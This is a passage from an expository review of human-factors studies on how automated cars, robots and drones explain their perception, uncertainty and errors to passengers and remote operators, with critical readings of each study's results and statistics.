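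One participant in the three-day study suggested a compromise. The car could highlight every pedestrian, "so I know the car is registering them", and add a further mark only to those who are crossing. This would still show what the car has detected while making the display less busy.

### How well the evidence supports the claim

The evidence that displays raise situation awareness is strongest for knowledge of the road. The table sorts the results by what the researchers measured.

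| Study | People | Measure of awareness | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindemann and colleagues | 32 | Factual test | The road and the car's actions | Higher with the display |
| Lindemann and colleagues | 32 | Self-rating | The person's own awareness | Higher with the display |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | 340 | Factual test | The road | Higher with any message |
| Wiegand and colleagues | 16 | Scored descriptions | The road and the car's reasons | Higher after the explanation |
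| Colley and colleagues, simulated drive | 32 | Self-rating (SART) | The person's own awareness | Higher with the full windscreen overlay |
| Colley and colleagues, real drive | 41 | Self-rating (SART) | The person's own awareness | Higher with the overlay |
| Colley and colleagues, eight groups | 216 | Self-rating (SART) | The person's own awareness | No significant difference |
| Jansen and colleagues | 50 | Self-rating (SART) | The person's own awareness | No significant change over three days |

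The two experiments that used factual tests and compared results with and without explanations both found large gains. The gains are more likely to be real because the displays were very different: one showed outlines in a simulator, and the other showed text in short videos. But in both experiments, the researchers controlled what the display contained. A display that is always right can only help someone who believes it, but one that sometimes leaves out a pedestrian may draw attention to the marked objects and away from that person. Gains measured with a perfect display can't show how often that would happen.

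The three studies that used neural networks on footage from Ulm contained real errors but relied on ratings. The experiments with factual tests had no missed detections, so no experiment factually tested whether people knew about missed detections. The closest was the question about the car's range, and the overlays made no significant difference to the answers.

### Objects without a highlight

Designers argue that an overlay should still show people what a car has missed. If it colours every object the car has detected, any uncoloured object must be undetected. A passenger who sees an uncoloured pedestrian could then work out that the car might not brake for her. Colley and colleagues therefore recommended marking all relevant objects, in the side windows as well as the windscreen. In both the 2021 and 2022 papers, they said they assumed people would take an unmarked object to be undetected,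 but they did not test this.

Some viewers do reason this way. A participant in the first 2021 study wrote that the overlay had made it possible to understand "what the car is seeing and what not". The people in the three-day study who complained about missed pedestrians and a moped had noticed missing colours and blamed the network. But these comments came from people who chose to write them, so they don't show how many others saw the same uncoloured pedestrians and didn't notice that the colour was missing, or noticed but concluded nothing from it.

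The ratings from the simulated drive are more systematic but harder to interpret. People rated the car as significantly better at recognising signposts when the overlay coloured both signposts and moving objects than when it coloured only moving objects or when there was no overlay. The simulated car was the same with both overlays. Coloured signposts may have convinced people that the car could detect signs, or people may have taken the missing colour as evidence that it had not detected them. If the second explanation were right, ratings should have been lower with the partial overlay than with none, because a missing colour means nothing when nothing is coloured. The researchers report no significant difference between those two conditions.

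The 216-person experiment offers little support for the argument either. Its detection layer came from an imperfect network, so viewers who spotted uncoloured pedestrians should have become less willing to agree that the car recognised every pedestrian. The researchers report that predictions lowered this rating but report no such effect for the detection layer. Perhaps the network missed too few people in the video, or viewers paid more attention to the many it had coloured, since seeing a red pedestrian is much easier than noticing that one of several isn't red.

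The inference can also be wrong. With the partial overlay, a viewer who assumed that uncoloured signposts were undetected would have been mistaken, because the designers had left them out on purpose. Flicker causes a similar problem, since a pedestrian may briefly lose her colour while the car's tracking software still has her in the scene model. If the colours come from a different output than the one used to steer the car, a viewer can't be sure from the presence or absence of colour what the car will do.

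A freeze-probe test could check the designers' argument by asking viewers which numbered pedestrians the network had detected and which it had missed. If the argument is right, viewers who saw the overlay should answer more accurately than viewers who saw the plain video. The test could also include a few objects that the car had detected but the designers had left uncoloured, to measure how often viewers wrongly assume that the car missed them.

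## Telling people about uncertainty and perception errors

The output of perception software is often uncertain and sometimes wrong. A designer can show people this uncertainty and these errors or hide them, for instance by holding a flickering label steady or by using the broader label "road user" for a cyclist the software classifies poorly.

A machine can convey uncertainty in words, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or with a graded visual cue, such as a line that turns from blue to red as a prediction becomes less certain. It can also describe the scene as it perceives it, including any errors. For example, if a car mistakes a crossing pedestrian for a cyclist, it tells the passenger, who can see the pedestrian, that it is stopping for a cyclist.

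A confidence level or a colour depends on the machine's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, so if the machine misclassifies someone with high confidence, the display will show no uncertainty. The figure of 78% is also useful only if the machine is well calibrated. An explanation can expose a misclassification without such an estimate, because the passenger can compare it with what she sees on the road. But she has to be looking, and she has to recognise that the car has misperceived something rather than just described it badly.

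### The transparency paradox experiment

Omeiza and colleagues tested how passengers react to such mistakes, using the template explainer and edited sentences described earlier. Their 39 participants, 28 of them licensed drivers, wore a virtual-reality headset in a driving simulator. Each took three rides of about four to five minutes through the same virtual city, in varying order. A voice announced nearby objects and gave reasons for the car's actions. The explanations were vague on one ride and specific on the other two. About 5% of the explanations on one of the specific rides contained a perception error, compared with about 50% on the other.

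During each ride, participants could press a button whenever the car's explanation or decision made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. After the ride, they rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

| Average | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Feeling of wanting to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
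| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Anxiety was significantly higher on the ride with 50% errors than on the vague ride (p = 0.003) or the ride with 5% errors (p = 0.01). Button presses followed the same pattern.

The results for perceived safety are less clear than the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations "led to lower feelings of safety". The vague ride scored almost the same as the ride with 5% errors, and it did not differ significantly from either of the other rides. The researchers call the drop in perceived safety from 5% to 50% errors significant but give no p-value. The published ranks imply p-values of about 0.03 for that comparison and about 0.07 for the vague ride against the one with 50% errors. Those two results are too close to support a claim that passengers felt safer with specific explanations than with vague ones.

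Passengers wanted to take over more on the ride with 50% errors than on the vague one (p = 0.017), though none of them could actually do so. The researchers apparently forgot to correct the p-value for multiple comparisons, which would raise it to about 0.05. The two specific rides did not differ significantly.

Omeiza and colleagues use "transparency paradox" for the idea that beyond some point, more transparency makes people more anxious. Comparing the two rides with specific explanations can't show this, because they were equally detailed and differed in how many mistakes passengers heard. It is better to compare the vague ride with the specific ride that had 50% errors. The errors never affected the driving, so the vague ride would have looked and sounded the same whether the car had misclassified nothing or half of what it met. This comparison therefore tests hiding many errors against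 revealing them, and anxiety was lower when they were hidden.

Each type of explanation had its own route, so differences between the streets may have contributed to the results. Five comments about the ride with 50% errors mentioned aggressive manoeuvres, compared with one about the vague ride. The error rates were also too far apart to show how passengers would react to a car that was wrong one time in ten. The researchers based the 5% rate on published classifiers, which meant a single wrong explanation, and chose 50% because they assumed it would be enough to affect people.

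It is also debatable whether the passengers' anxiety was needless. The errors were harmless because the researchers had added them after the simulated car had driven the route, but the passengers did not know this. Anyone in a real car that mistook pedestrians for cyclists and green lights for broken ones would have good reason to worry. After seeing the errors, one participant sensibly wanted more control at traffic lights in particular, because a person could better judge whether a light was working.

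Nobody tested what the passengers understood, but one comment suggests that a test might have found misunderstandings. One participant wrote about the vague ride, in which the explanation said "vehicle" instead of "van", that "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". The explanation sounded right because it was too general to be wrong, and this participant took that as evidence of good perception.

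### Wrong explanations of good driving

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) kept the driving identical and changed only the explanation. Their 232 American participants, mostly young women, watched videos of 10 to 30 seconds in which a simulated car responded correctly to situations such as a sudden merge or a pedestrian in the road. Each participant saw nine scenes in three versions. In one version, the explanation was correct ("Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"). In another, it gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as mentioning a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. In the third, the action was wrong too, with the car saying it was merging right while it was slowing down.

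| Average rating (0 to 10) | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between versions was significant (p < 0.001). The share of answers in which people preferred to rely on the car rather than take control also fell, from 37% to 24% and then 16%.

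The researchers were surprised that people thought less of the car's driving even though it had driven equally well each time. But this response is reasonable if people treat the explanation as a report of the car's scene model. A car that announces a merge while braking may be about to do something dangerous, even if it has done nothing wrong yet. Participants did react to that possibility, and their confidence in the driving was another 0.45 points lower when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash.

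The inference fails if separate software writes the explanations, as in some of the designs described earlier, because the car might have detected the pedestrian correctly and only the sentence would be wrong. Participants could not tell a perception error from a language error. The two could not be separated in this experiment anyway, because the researchers wrote the sentences themselves.

The design may also have exaggerated the effect. Participants saw the same scene three times with different sentences, so they could easily tell that the study was about the sentences. Afterwards, they rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability, but people may not do so on an ordinary commute. A single wrong reason lowered comfort by more than a point in this study. In Omeiza and colleagues' simulator, one wrong explanation out of 22 had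 no visible ill effect, but people there rated a whole ride, most of which was explained correctly.

Participants' general trust in automated vehicles did not change significantly over the session, but they felt they understood less about why such vehicles make their decisions (p < 0.001). They may actually have understood less after watching 18 videos with wrong explanations, but the researchers did not test their understanding either.

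### Uncertain predictions

In both of these experiments, the car expressed no uncertainty, even when it was wrong. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, conveyed uncertainty by drawing lines on the road to show where the car and the vehicles around it were likely to go.

In the first study, 280 Americans each watched one simulated ride of about two minutes. Twelve groups saw lines that varied in shape and in whether they used colour, fading, both or neither to show uncertainty, and a thirteenth saw no lines. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, perceived safety, mental workload or self-rated situation awareness. With only about 20 people in each group, the study could have missed small or moderate differences.

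The researchers acknowledge in the paper that no design for conveying uncertainty was clearly best, although the abstract reports that colour was. They chose colour partly because of earlier work. The cue was also not very informative. Each line ran from blue near the vehicle to red at its far end, so a viewer could learn that the distant future is harder to predict, but not which of two approaching cars the software was less sure about.

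The second study used an almost seven-minute video of a real drive and a neural network that predicted other vehicles' paths for the next three seconds. The network calculated six possible paths for each vehicle and the probability of each, but the display showed only the most probable one to avoid clutter. If the software predicted that a car might go straight on or turn left, the display would have shown a single line, and the colours along that line could not show the alternative.

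The 238 participants saw the car's own planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. Trust was higher with the planned path than without it (3.71 compared with 3.41 out of 5, p = 0.004), but in the 216-person experiment in the last section, a planned path lowered trust. The newer video showed quieter streets, which may partly explain the difference.

According to the abstract, showing other vehicles' predicted paths improved perceived safety, but the results section reports no significant effect. The borderline result in that section (p = 0.05) is for showing the car's own path. Self-rated situation awareness did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

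People who saw the predictions did rate the car's steering and braking about 0.4 points higher out of 7, even though all the groups had watched the same drive, with a human at the wheel. The impressive display improved their opinion of the driving itself. Kaufman and colleagues found the opposite effect when wrong sentences lowered people's opinion of good driving.

These results don't show what the uncertainty colours contributed, because every line in the second study had them. One participant wrote that the colours on the car's own path raised doubts about whether it could drive. Such doubts would be a failure if the designer wants people to relax, but might be a success if the designer wants them to have a realistic idea of the software. To judge whether the doubts were realistic, someone would have to check whether they arose where the software was likely to be wrong.

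### Uncertainty cues and takeovers

Colley and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2013 that measured how drivers took control from an automated system as well as how much they trusted it. Helldin and colleagues used bars to show drivers how certain the automation was. Drivers who saw the bars took control more quickly but trusted the automation less. Beller and colleagues displayed a humanlike symbol when the system reached its limits. Drivers who saw the symbol had more time left before a collision when they took over, and had higher trust and situation awareness.

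Kunze and colleagues (2019) moved the uncertainty cue from the instruments to a light strip and a vibrating seat, so that drivers could keep their eyes on the road. Omeiza and colleagues report that this reduced workload and improved takeovers. They also describe an animated heartbeat display that Kunze's team used to show several levels of uncertainty. That display helped operators adjust their trust and raised their situation awareness.

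The cues may have had opposite effects on trust because they appeared at different times. Bars that show certainty throughout a drive remind people that the system is fallible even when it is working well. A symbol that appears only at the system's limits gives drivers no sign of trouble during the rest of the drive, and each correct warning is evidence that the system can detect those limits. Drivers' prior trust could also matter, since an accurate cue should lower trust that was too high and raise trust that was too low.

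An average trust rating is therefore weak evidence of whether a cue worked. A driver who trusts the system a lot on a clear motorway and very little in heavy snow may give the same overall rating as one who trusts it moderately everywhere, but she will be more prepared to take over in the snow.

The takeover results are better evidence that these cues are useful, though they don't show that drivers understood the machine's perception. A light or vibration that made drivers look up would help even if they had no idea what the software was unsure about. Comparing an uncertainty cue with a plain alert given at the same moments would test whether conveying uncertainty helps beyond getting drivers' attention.

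### A robot with a faulty camera

It is harder for people to know when to ignore a machine than when to heed it. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, tested this with a simulated robot that scouted buildings for a human partner. The robot had a sensor for chemical and other weapons, a camera to detect gunmen and a microphone to pick up conversations. It reported each building as safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal in the simulation, and the participant then had to search the whole town again.

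The robot chose its reports by solving a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), a mathematical description of a task in which the true state of the world is hidden. It kept a probability for each danger and updated it with each sensor reading:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the reading if the danger is present ÷ chance of the reading if it is absent)

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that gunmen are inside. It assumes its camera misses gunmen one time in ten and never sees any who aren't there, so a clear image lowers the odds to 1 to 10. If the microphone then picks up talk that is six times as likely with gunmen inside as without, the odds rise to 6 to 10. The robot may still report that the building is safe, but its confidence has dropped from 91% to 63%.

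In half of the groups, the robot's camera was broken and failed to detect gunmen, so the robot sometimes called a dangerous building safe. Its confidence tended to be lower in those cases because the other sensors contradicted the camera. Participants worked with the same robot for three missions of eight buildings each. Depending on the group, the robot gave only its verdict or added the readings of two sensors (the weapons sensor and the camera), the readings of all three, or its confidence as a percentage. The table shows the averages for the robot with the broken camera.

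| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt understanding of its decisions (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |

In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), a robot gave people recommendations that were right 80% of the time. People who got no explanation did worse than they would have by always following the recommendations. Evidently they knew the robot was sometimes wrong but couldn't tell when. People who saw the readings from three sensors or a confidence level did better than they would have by always following the recommendations, so they must have ignored at least some of the wrong ones.

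Showing people the readings of only the camera and the weapons sensor did not help because people could not check the camera against another source. A report that the camera has found no gunmen is unreliable if the camera is broken, and the weapons sensor can't detect gunmen. The microphone provided a second source of information about them. When the robot was always right, none of the explanations made a significant difference.

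These results may somewhat overstate how much the explanations helped. The researchers excluded 18 of the 220 recruits for incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations. If people who found the messages tiresome or confusing were more likely to give up, those who remained would have done better than average.

*Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) later also tested whether people knew what was wrong with the robot. The 61 participants, from an American military college, completed eight missions of 15 buildings. The robot was wrong about three buildings in each mission, and it stated its confidence on half of the missions. After each mission, participants had to name the parts that needed repair, which were the units that processed sound and video.

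| | No explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Named the faulty parts | 41% | 28% |

Wang and colleagues point out that people who knew the robot's confidence followed its recommendations about as often as the robot was right (80%). That match alone proves little, because someone who followed four out of five recommendations at random would be right only 68% of the time. Combining the percentage of recommendations followed with the percentage of correct decisions is more informative, because it shows how often people rejected wrong recommendations. The robot was wrong in 20% of cases, so these rejections make up (20 + correct − followed) ÷ 2 per cent of all decisions. That is about 13%, or two-thirds of the wrong recommendations, when people knew the robot's confidence,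 and roughly zero when they did not.

A stated confidence level helped people judge when to ignore the robot. It also made them feel that they understood the robot better, although they became worse at naming the fault (p = 0.001). The researchers suggest that people who saw the confidence level stopped thinking about where the recommendation came from, while the others had to work out what was wrong. A percentage contains no information about cameras or microphones, so people's stronger sense of understanding looks like false confidence.

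On some missions, the robot also admitted each mistake afterwards and promised to update its algorithms. This had no significant overall effect on trust or decisions. Participants never worked with the same robot again, so they could not see whether it kept its promise.

The rise in trust in both experiments is harder to interpret. Gurney and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 data and found that people whose choices had turned out well rated the robot as more benevolent and principled than others did, even after controlling for which version they had worked with. Explanations that lead to better decisions may therefore raise trust partly because people are pleased with the outcome.

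### Passengers and operators

A back-seat passenger with no access to controls gains little from hearing that the car has mistaken a van for a bus. She can't correct the mistake, and it may never matter. Omeiza and colleagues' results suggest that frequent errors would make her anxious, and Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that she would prefer to drive herself. If the car drives better than she does, telling her about the mistake has made her less comfortable and perhaps less safe.

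The opposing argument is that nobody can tell from one uneventful ride which errors are harmless. In Tempe, the changing labels affected where the software expected the woman to go. The same labeling errors on an empty road would have had no consequences, and a designer might have seen no reason to show them. If displays hide errors until one affects the driving, the people in the car get no warning that such errors occur.

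For passengers, a reasonable compromise is an explanation that is vague but true, such as "Stopping for a road user". It leaves out details they can't use and doesn't give them a false belief about the car. It can still make them think better of the software than they should, so they should be able to find out how often it makes mistakes before they decide to ride.

Keeping an operator comfortable is a poor reason to hide errors from her if she can intervene, because a machine that is often wrong should worry her. But she needs help telling which errors matter. Uber did not want its operators to take over just because the system had misclassified something, and an operator who reacted to every wrong label would often interrupt safe driving. The same applies to a driver who supervises her own car, even if she would prefer to be treated as a passenger.

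A confidence level can help with that decision, but an operator also needs to know what it is based on. The robot's confidence fell only when another sensor contradicted the broken camera. In the worked example, the robot would have reported a safe building with 91% confidence if the gunmen had kept quiet. An operator who knew the camera was faulty would have put on the protective gear anyway. People might learn about the fault from reports from all three sensors, but Wang and colleagues asked participants about repairs only in the experiment without such reports.

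## Operators who supervise robots and vehicles from a distance

An operator in another building, or on a ship above an underwater vehicle, usually can't check the screen against the scene itself, as someone in a car can by looking at the road. She learns about the scene through the same sensors that feed the machine's model of it, so when the model is wrong she may have nothing to compare it with. If a drone reports a person under some trees and its video is too blurred to show whether anyone is there, she has to believe the report, reject it or send the drone closer.

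*Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a thesis on robots for jobs such as exploring the sea and inspecting pipelines, identifies two further difficulties. The connection to the robot carries little data, and the people in charge often have a limited technical understanding of the robot.

One person may also have to watch several machines. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites simulated surveillance missions in which one operator controlled four vehicles. The operator's workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and the mission suffered, particularly when the operator had to communicate. Giving the machines more autonomy may not solve this. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI systems, warns that people may become less able to detect and respond to failures as autonomy increases.

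### The SAT model

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is a widely used scheme for deciding what a machine should report. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published it in 2014. They took Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and worked out what a machine must disclose to support each one. The example messages below come from an imaginary drone searching for a missing walker.

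| Level | What the machine discloses | Example message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, current actions and condition | "Searching the north field at 30 metres. Battery 62%." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the limits it works under | "Flying lower and slower because mist reduces what the camera can detect." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen and how sure it is | "The search will take 12 minutes longer. 70% chance of finishing on this battery." |

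The levels sort information by its purpose, so a message can fit its level and still be false. Suppose the drone's software has mistaken a dirty lens for mist. The first message is still correct, but the second is false, and the third depends on the second. An operator who believes all three knows what is in the drone's scene model but is wrong about the weather.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also sorts the functions of a transparent system by level of situation awareness. Its committee expects transparency to become more necessary because AI systems change over time and training may be short, which will inevitably leave gaps in people's mental models.

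Researchers test the model by adding the levels one at a time and measuring performance, trust and workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which operators defended a base with unmanned land, air and sea vehicles. Software proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and the operators had to choose the best one.

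In a similar task, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had the software recommend a first and a second choice for each mission. The first choice was wrong in three of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Each operator worked with level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and all three levels. Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, but workload and response times did not.

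These operators could check the software's plan against what they knew from other sources, just as people could use the microphone to check the scouting robot's broken camera. The experiment doesn't show that a fuller report would help someone who has only the report.

### Searching a collapsed building

Another experiment tested similar information in a rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. Sixty-one people followed a robot through a partly collapsed building on its camera feed. They had to report victims, fires and other hazards, and whenever the robot stopped, they had one minute to find out why. The feed was actually a recorded video, and experimenters typed the robot's replies from a script.

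The baseline group had a fixed map and could ask the robot only where it was, which supports level 1 at most. A second group also had a live map and status lights for problems such as low battery, overheating and gas leaks. A third group had only the fixed map but could ask the robot anything relevant to the mission, including "Why are you stopped?" The fourth group had the live map and the lights, and could ask the same questions as the third.

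| Compared with the baseline group | Live map and lights | Full answers | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness score | Higher (p = 0.027) | Higher (p = 0.001) | Higher (p = 0.001) |
| Workload rating | Lower (p = 0.034) | No significant difference | Lower (p = 0.003) |

The three better-informed groups did not differ significantly from one another. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between any of the groups, but it fell sharply in the second mission, when the robot stopped six times instead of twice.

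More information probably lowered workload because the baseline group still had to find out why the robot had stopped, using little more than the camera picture.

Participants earned awareness points for finding victims, identifying hazards and explaining stoppages, so the score measured performance as much as awareness. They got full marks for explaining a stoppage if they saw the "stuck" light and typed that the robot was stuck. The scripted faults also never included a false light. When the camera signal failed, no light changed, and participants had to recognise the fault from the static on the screen.

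### Several drones at once

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) describe an interface that lets one person supervise several search drones in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. The screen shows a map on one side and the drones' video on the other. They deliberately included false reports.

In the first version, each explanation covered what the drone had detected, what it was doing in response and why, and how its speed and altitude would change. When 26 students from a course on drone software tried this version, 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time.

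The researchers then shortened the explanation to an event and an action, such as mist and "flying lower and slower", and placed it beside the drone on the map. A larger box with details and video frames appeared only if the drone's confidence in its decision was below a threshold. If a drone needed someone to take over, a controller icon blinked.

The threshold gives the operator less to look at when the drone is right, but it also hides evidence when the drone is wrong with high confidence. In one of the test videos, a drone wrongly detected mist with high confidence on a clear day, so the interface left out the larger box.

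To test the new version, the researchers analysed answers from 78 crowd workers with no experience operating drones, who each watched one mission of about 90 seconds. Seven people with drone experience watched all five missions. The video froze after a drone explained its behaviour, and participants described the situation and answered questions. The crowd workers also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The table shows the crowd workers' results.

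| Mission | Drones' reports | False report | Correct answers about the mission | Median workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | The person | 23% | 66 |
| 2 | Mist | None | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| 3 (short explanations) | Mist and a person | The mist | 39.5% | 86 |
| 4 (detailed explanations) | Mist and a person | The mist | 32% | 84.5 |
| 5 | A mechanical failure and a change of route | None | 49% | 74 |

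In the first mission, 87.5% of the crowd workers understood that the drone was tracking something it had classified as a person. But they answered most questions about the mission incorrectly, and five of the seven experts also believed a person was there. They knew what the drone had registered but not what was on the ground, whereas an attentive operator in Tempe would have seen what was on the road without knowing what the vehicle had registered.

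Participants could have checked the report against the drone's video, which was on the screen. In the first mission, 81% of the crowd workers looked at the video or mentioned wanting to. But objects were hard to recognise from the air, and most complaints about this came from people who had watched that mission. When two drones reported events at once, only about 20% of the crowd workers said they had watched both videos.

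In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, people often accepted a false explanation even with the evidence in front of them. The researchers conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without question, but the study can't show this because every group received explanations.

They also conclude that short explanations are better when several things happen at once. With short explanations, 64% of the crowd workers were aware of both events and understood the drones' responses, compared with 48% with detailed ones. The conclusion is plausible, but the groups averaged only about 16 people, so the difference is only a few people. Workload was also slightly higher with the short explanations, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the detailed ones overloaded people.

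The researchers had also discarded 31 responses as vague or irrelevant, and some of these may have come from people who had not understood what they saw. (The exclusions they list would leave 75 participants, not 78.)

The experts did better with the short explanations too. Six of the seven were aware of both drones' actions in the third mission. In the fourth, five found the person but were unsure about the other event. In the fifth, all but one noticed the blinking request for help and said they would have taken control.

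### How many reasons to give

Search drones at least send video, but communication with underwater vehicles is limited and often unreliable, so an operator may have little more than a predicted path on a chart. If the vehicle starts to spiral upwards, the operator can't tell why.

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) built a chat system that answers questions about such behaviour. An expert watched videos of missions and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing, and the researchers turned these explanations into a decision tree. When an operator asks a question, the software compares the tree with the mission data received so far. It then lists the possible reasons and labels each as high (above 80%), medium or low (below 40%) confidence.

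The system therefore infers its answers from an expert's knowledge and whatever data have reached the surface, so the method works with any control software, even a neural network that nobody can inspect. But if a vehicle behaves in a way the expert has not described, the system may give a familiar but wrong reason.

The researchers compared three styles of answer with 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles, including some operators. Seven people saw each style, and each person watched three missions. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much the explanations had improved their understanding.

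| Style | Answer about a vehicle that is spiralling up | How such vehicles work | What the vehicle was doing | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | It is getting a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data, or moving to its safe depth of 5 metres | 5.05 | 5.57 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | It is getting a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68% |
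| Several short reasons | It is getting a GPS fix, or moving to its safe depth | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72% |

Answers that gave several short reasons received significantly higher ratings for both kinds of understanding, but the differences in trust were not significant. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues call the short answers less "sound", meaning less detailed, but the short answers in the table are no less true than the long ones.

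The title of their paper refers to "clear mental models", but they measured only self-ratings. Participants did not have to predict what a vehicle would do or work out the reason for an unexplained manoeuvre. The statistical test also appears to have treated each person's ratings of the three missions as if they came from different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

There is still a good argument for giving several reasons. In one mission, the most likely reason changed as more data arrived. An operator given only one reason would have started with the wrong one. With a list, she would have known that the reason was still uncertain.

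### Understanding and workload

Short explanations did better in the drone and underwater studies, but in the rescue experiment, people with more information reported a lower workload. These findings are compatible if the value of a detail depends on whether the operator needs it. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) expresses this idea mathematically.

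They studied explanations of a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how desirable it is to the machine. In one task, the aim was to cross a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and +1, and collect as much value as possible along the way. A full explanation would give all 25 values. A simpler one colours the squares in a few groups and gives each group one value. The information-bottleneck method chooses the groups by looking for the highest value of this expression:

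I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

X is the original information (which square it is), Y is what the person needs to know (how much the square is worth), and Z is the simplified version (which group the square is in). I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term measures how much the groups reveal about the values, and the second measures how much detail the explanation contains. β sets the penalty for detail, so a larger β leads to fewer, broader groups.

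If all 25 squares are equally likely, a single colour for the whole grid gives 0 bits of detail, five vertical strips give log₂ 5 (about 2.3 bits), and a separate colour for every square gives log₂ 25 (about 4.6 bits).

Two explanations with the same amount of detail can differ greatly in usefulness. For example, four squares worth 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1 might be coloured using only two colours. If the two good squares share one colour and the two bad ones share the other, a person who knows the average for each colour can guess every value to within 0.1. If 1 shares a colour with −1, and 0.8 with −0.8, both averages are zero and knowing the colours doesn't help the person guess the values.

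Sanneman and colleagues define distortion as the average squared error of the best possible guess. It is 0.01 for the first pair of colours and 0.82 for the second.

In the experiment, participants saw coloured grids with different amounts of detail and distortion. They ranked features by value, drew the best path and rated their workload with the NASA-TLX. In a second task, with different participants, values belonged to colours instead of locations, and the path ran through a grid of coloured samples. In each task, the values changed smoothly in one version and irregularly in the other. The researchers analysed answers from 45 people per task.

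| Correlation | Grid, irregular | Grid, smooth | Colours, irregular | Colours, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and correct ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 | −0.40 | −0.47 |
| Distortion and quality of path | −0.68 | −0.63 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Detail and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) | 0.18 (p = 0.11) | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |

People understood the values better when distortion was low. More detail tended to go with more work, but this correlation was significant in only one of the four versions. It was significant in both tasks when the researchers combined each task's two versions and accounted for differences between individuals.

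The very strong correlations with ranking partly follow from the design, because nobody can tell which of two squares is worth more if the explanation gives them the same colour. Drawing a path is a better test because people have to use what they have learned. In the colour task, people had to look at the explanation in one place and apply it in another, which may be why lower distortion did not clearly help. Drone operators had similar trouble matching the map to the videos beside it.

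The study was about a machine's goals, but the same reasoning could apply to what it has detected. For a drone operator, Y might be whether she needs to intervene. Grouping vans and lorries as "vehicles" does no harm if she would treat them the same way, but it could ruin the search if people and bags were both labelled "objects".

Designers can make this choice well only if they know which differences matter. Sanneman and colleagues could tell because they had the true values. Designers who have not foreseen a type of failure may remove evidence of it from the display, as smoothing would have done in Tempe.

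The right amount of detail may also change during a mission. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* tested explanations from an AI system that helped people diagnose spacecraft faults. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the more advanced explanations helped especially in those cases. An operator may therefore need little detail about routine events but much more about ambiguous ones, if she has time to read it.

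Researchers have to measure several things in the same experiment to judge such a trade-off. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared types of explanation on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and people's preferences. Preferences alone can mislead, as they did with the robot teammate that helped people build houses in Minecraft.

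### Remote driving with segmented video

In remote driving, the picture sent to the operator may have to be simplified. Detailed video takes a lot of bandwidth, which causes delays, and even a brief delay is dangerous when someone is steering remotely. One possible solution is to send a picture segmented by class, which takes less data.

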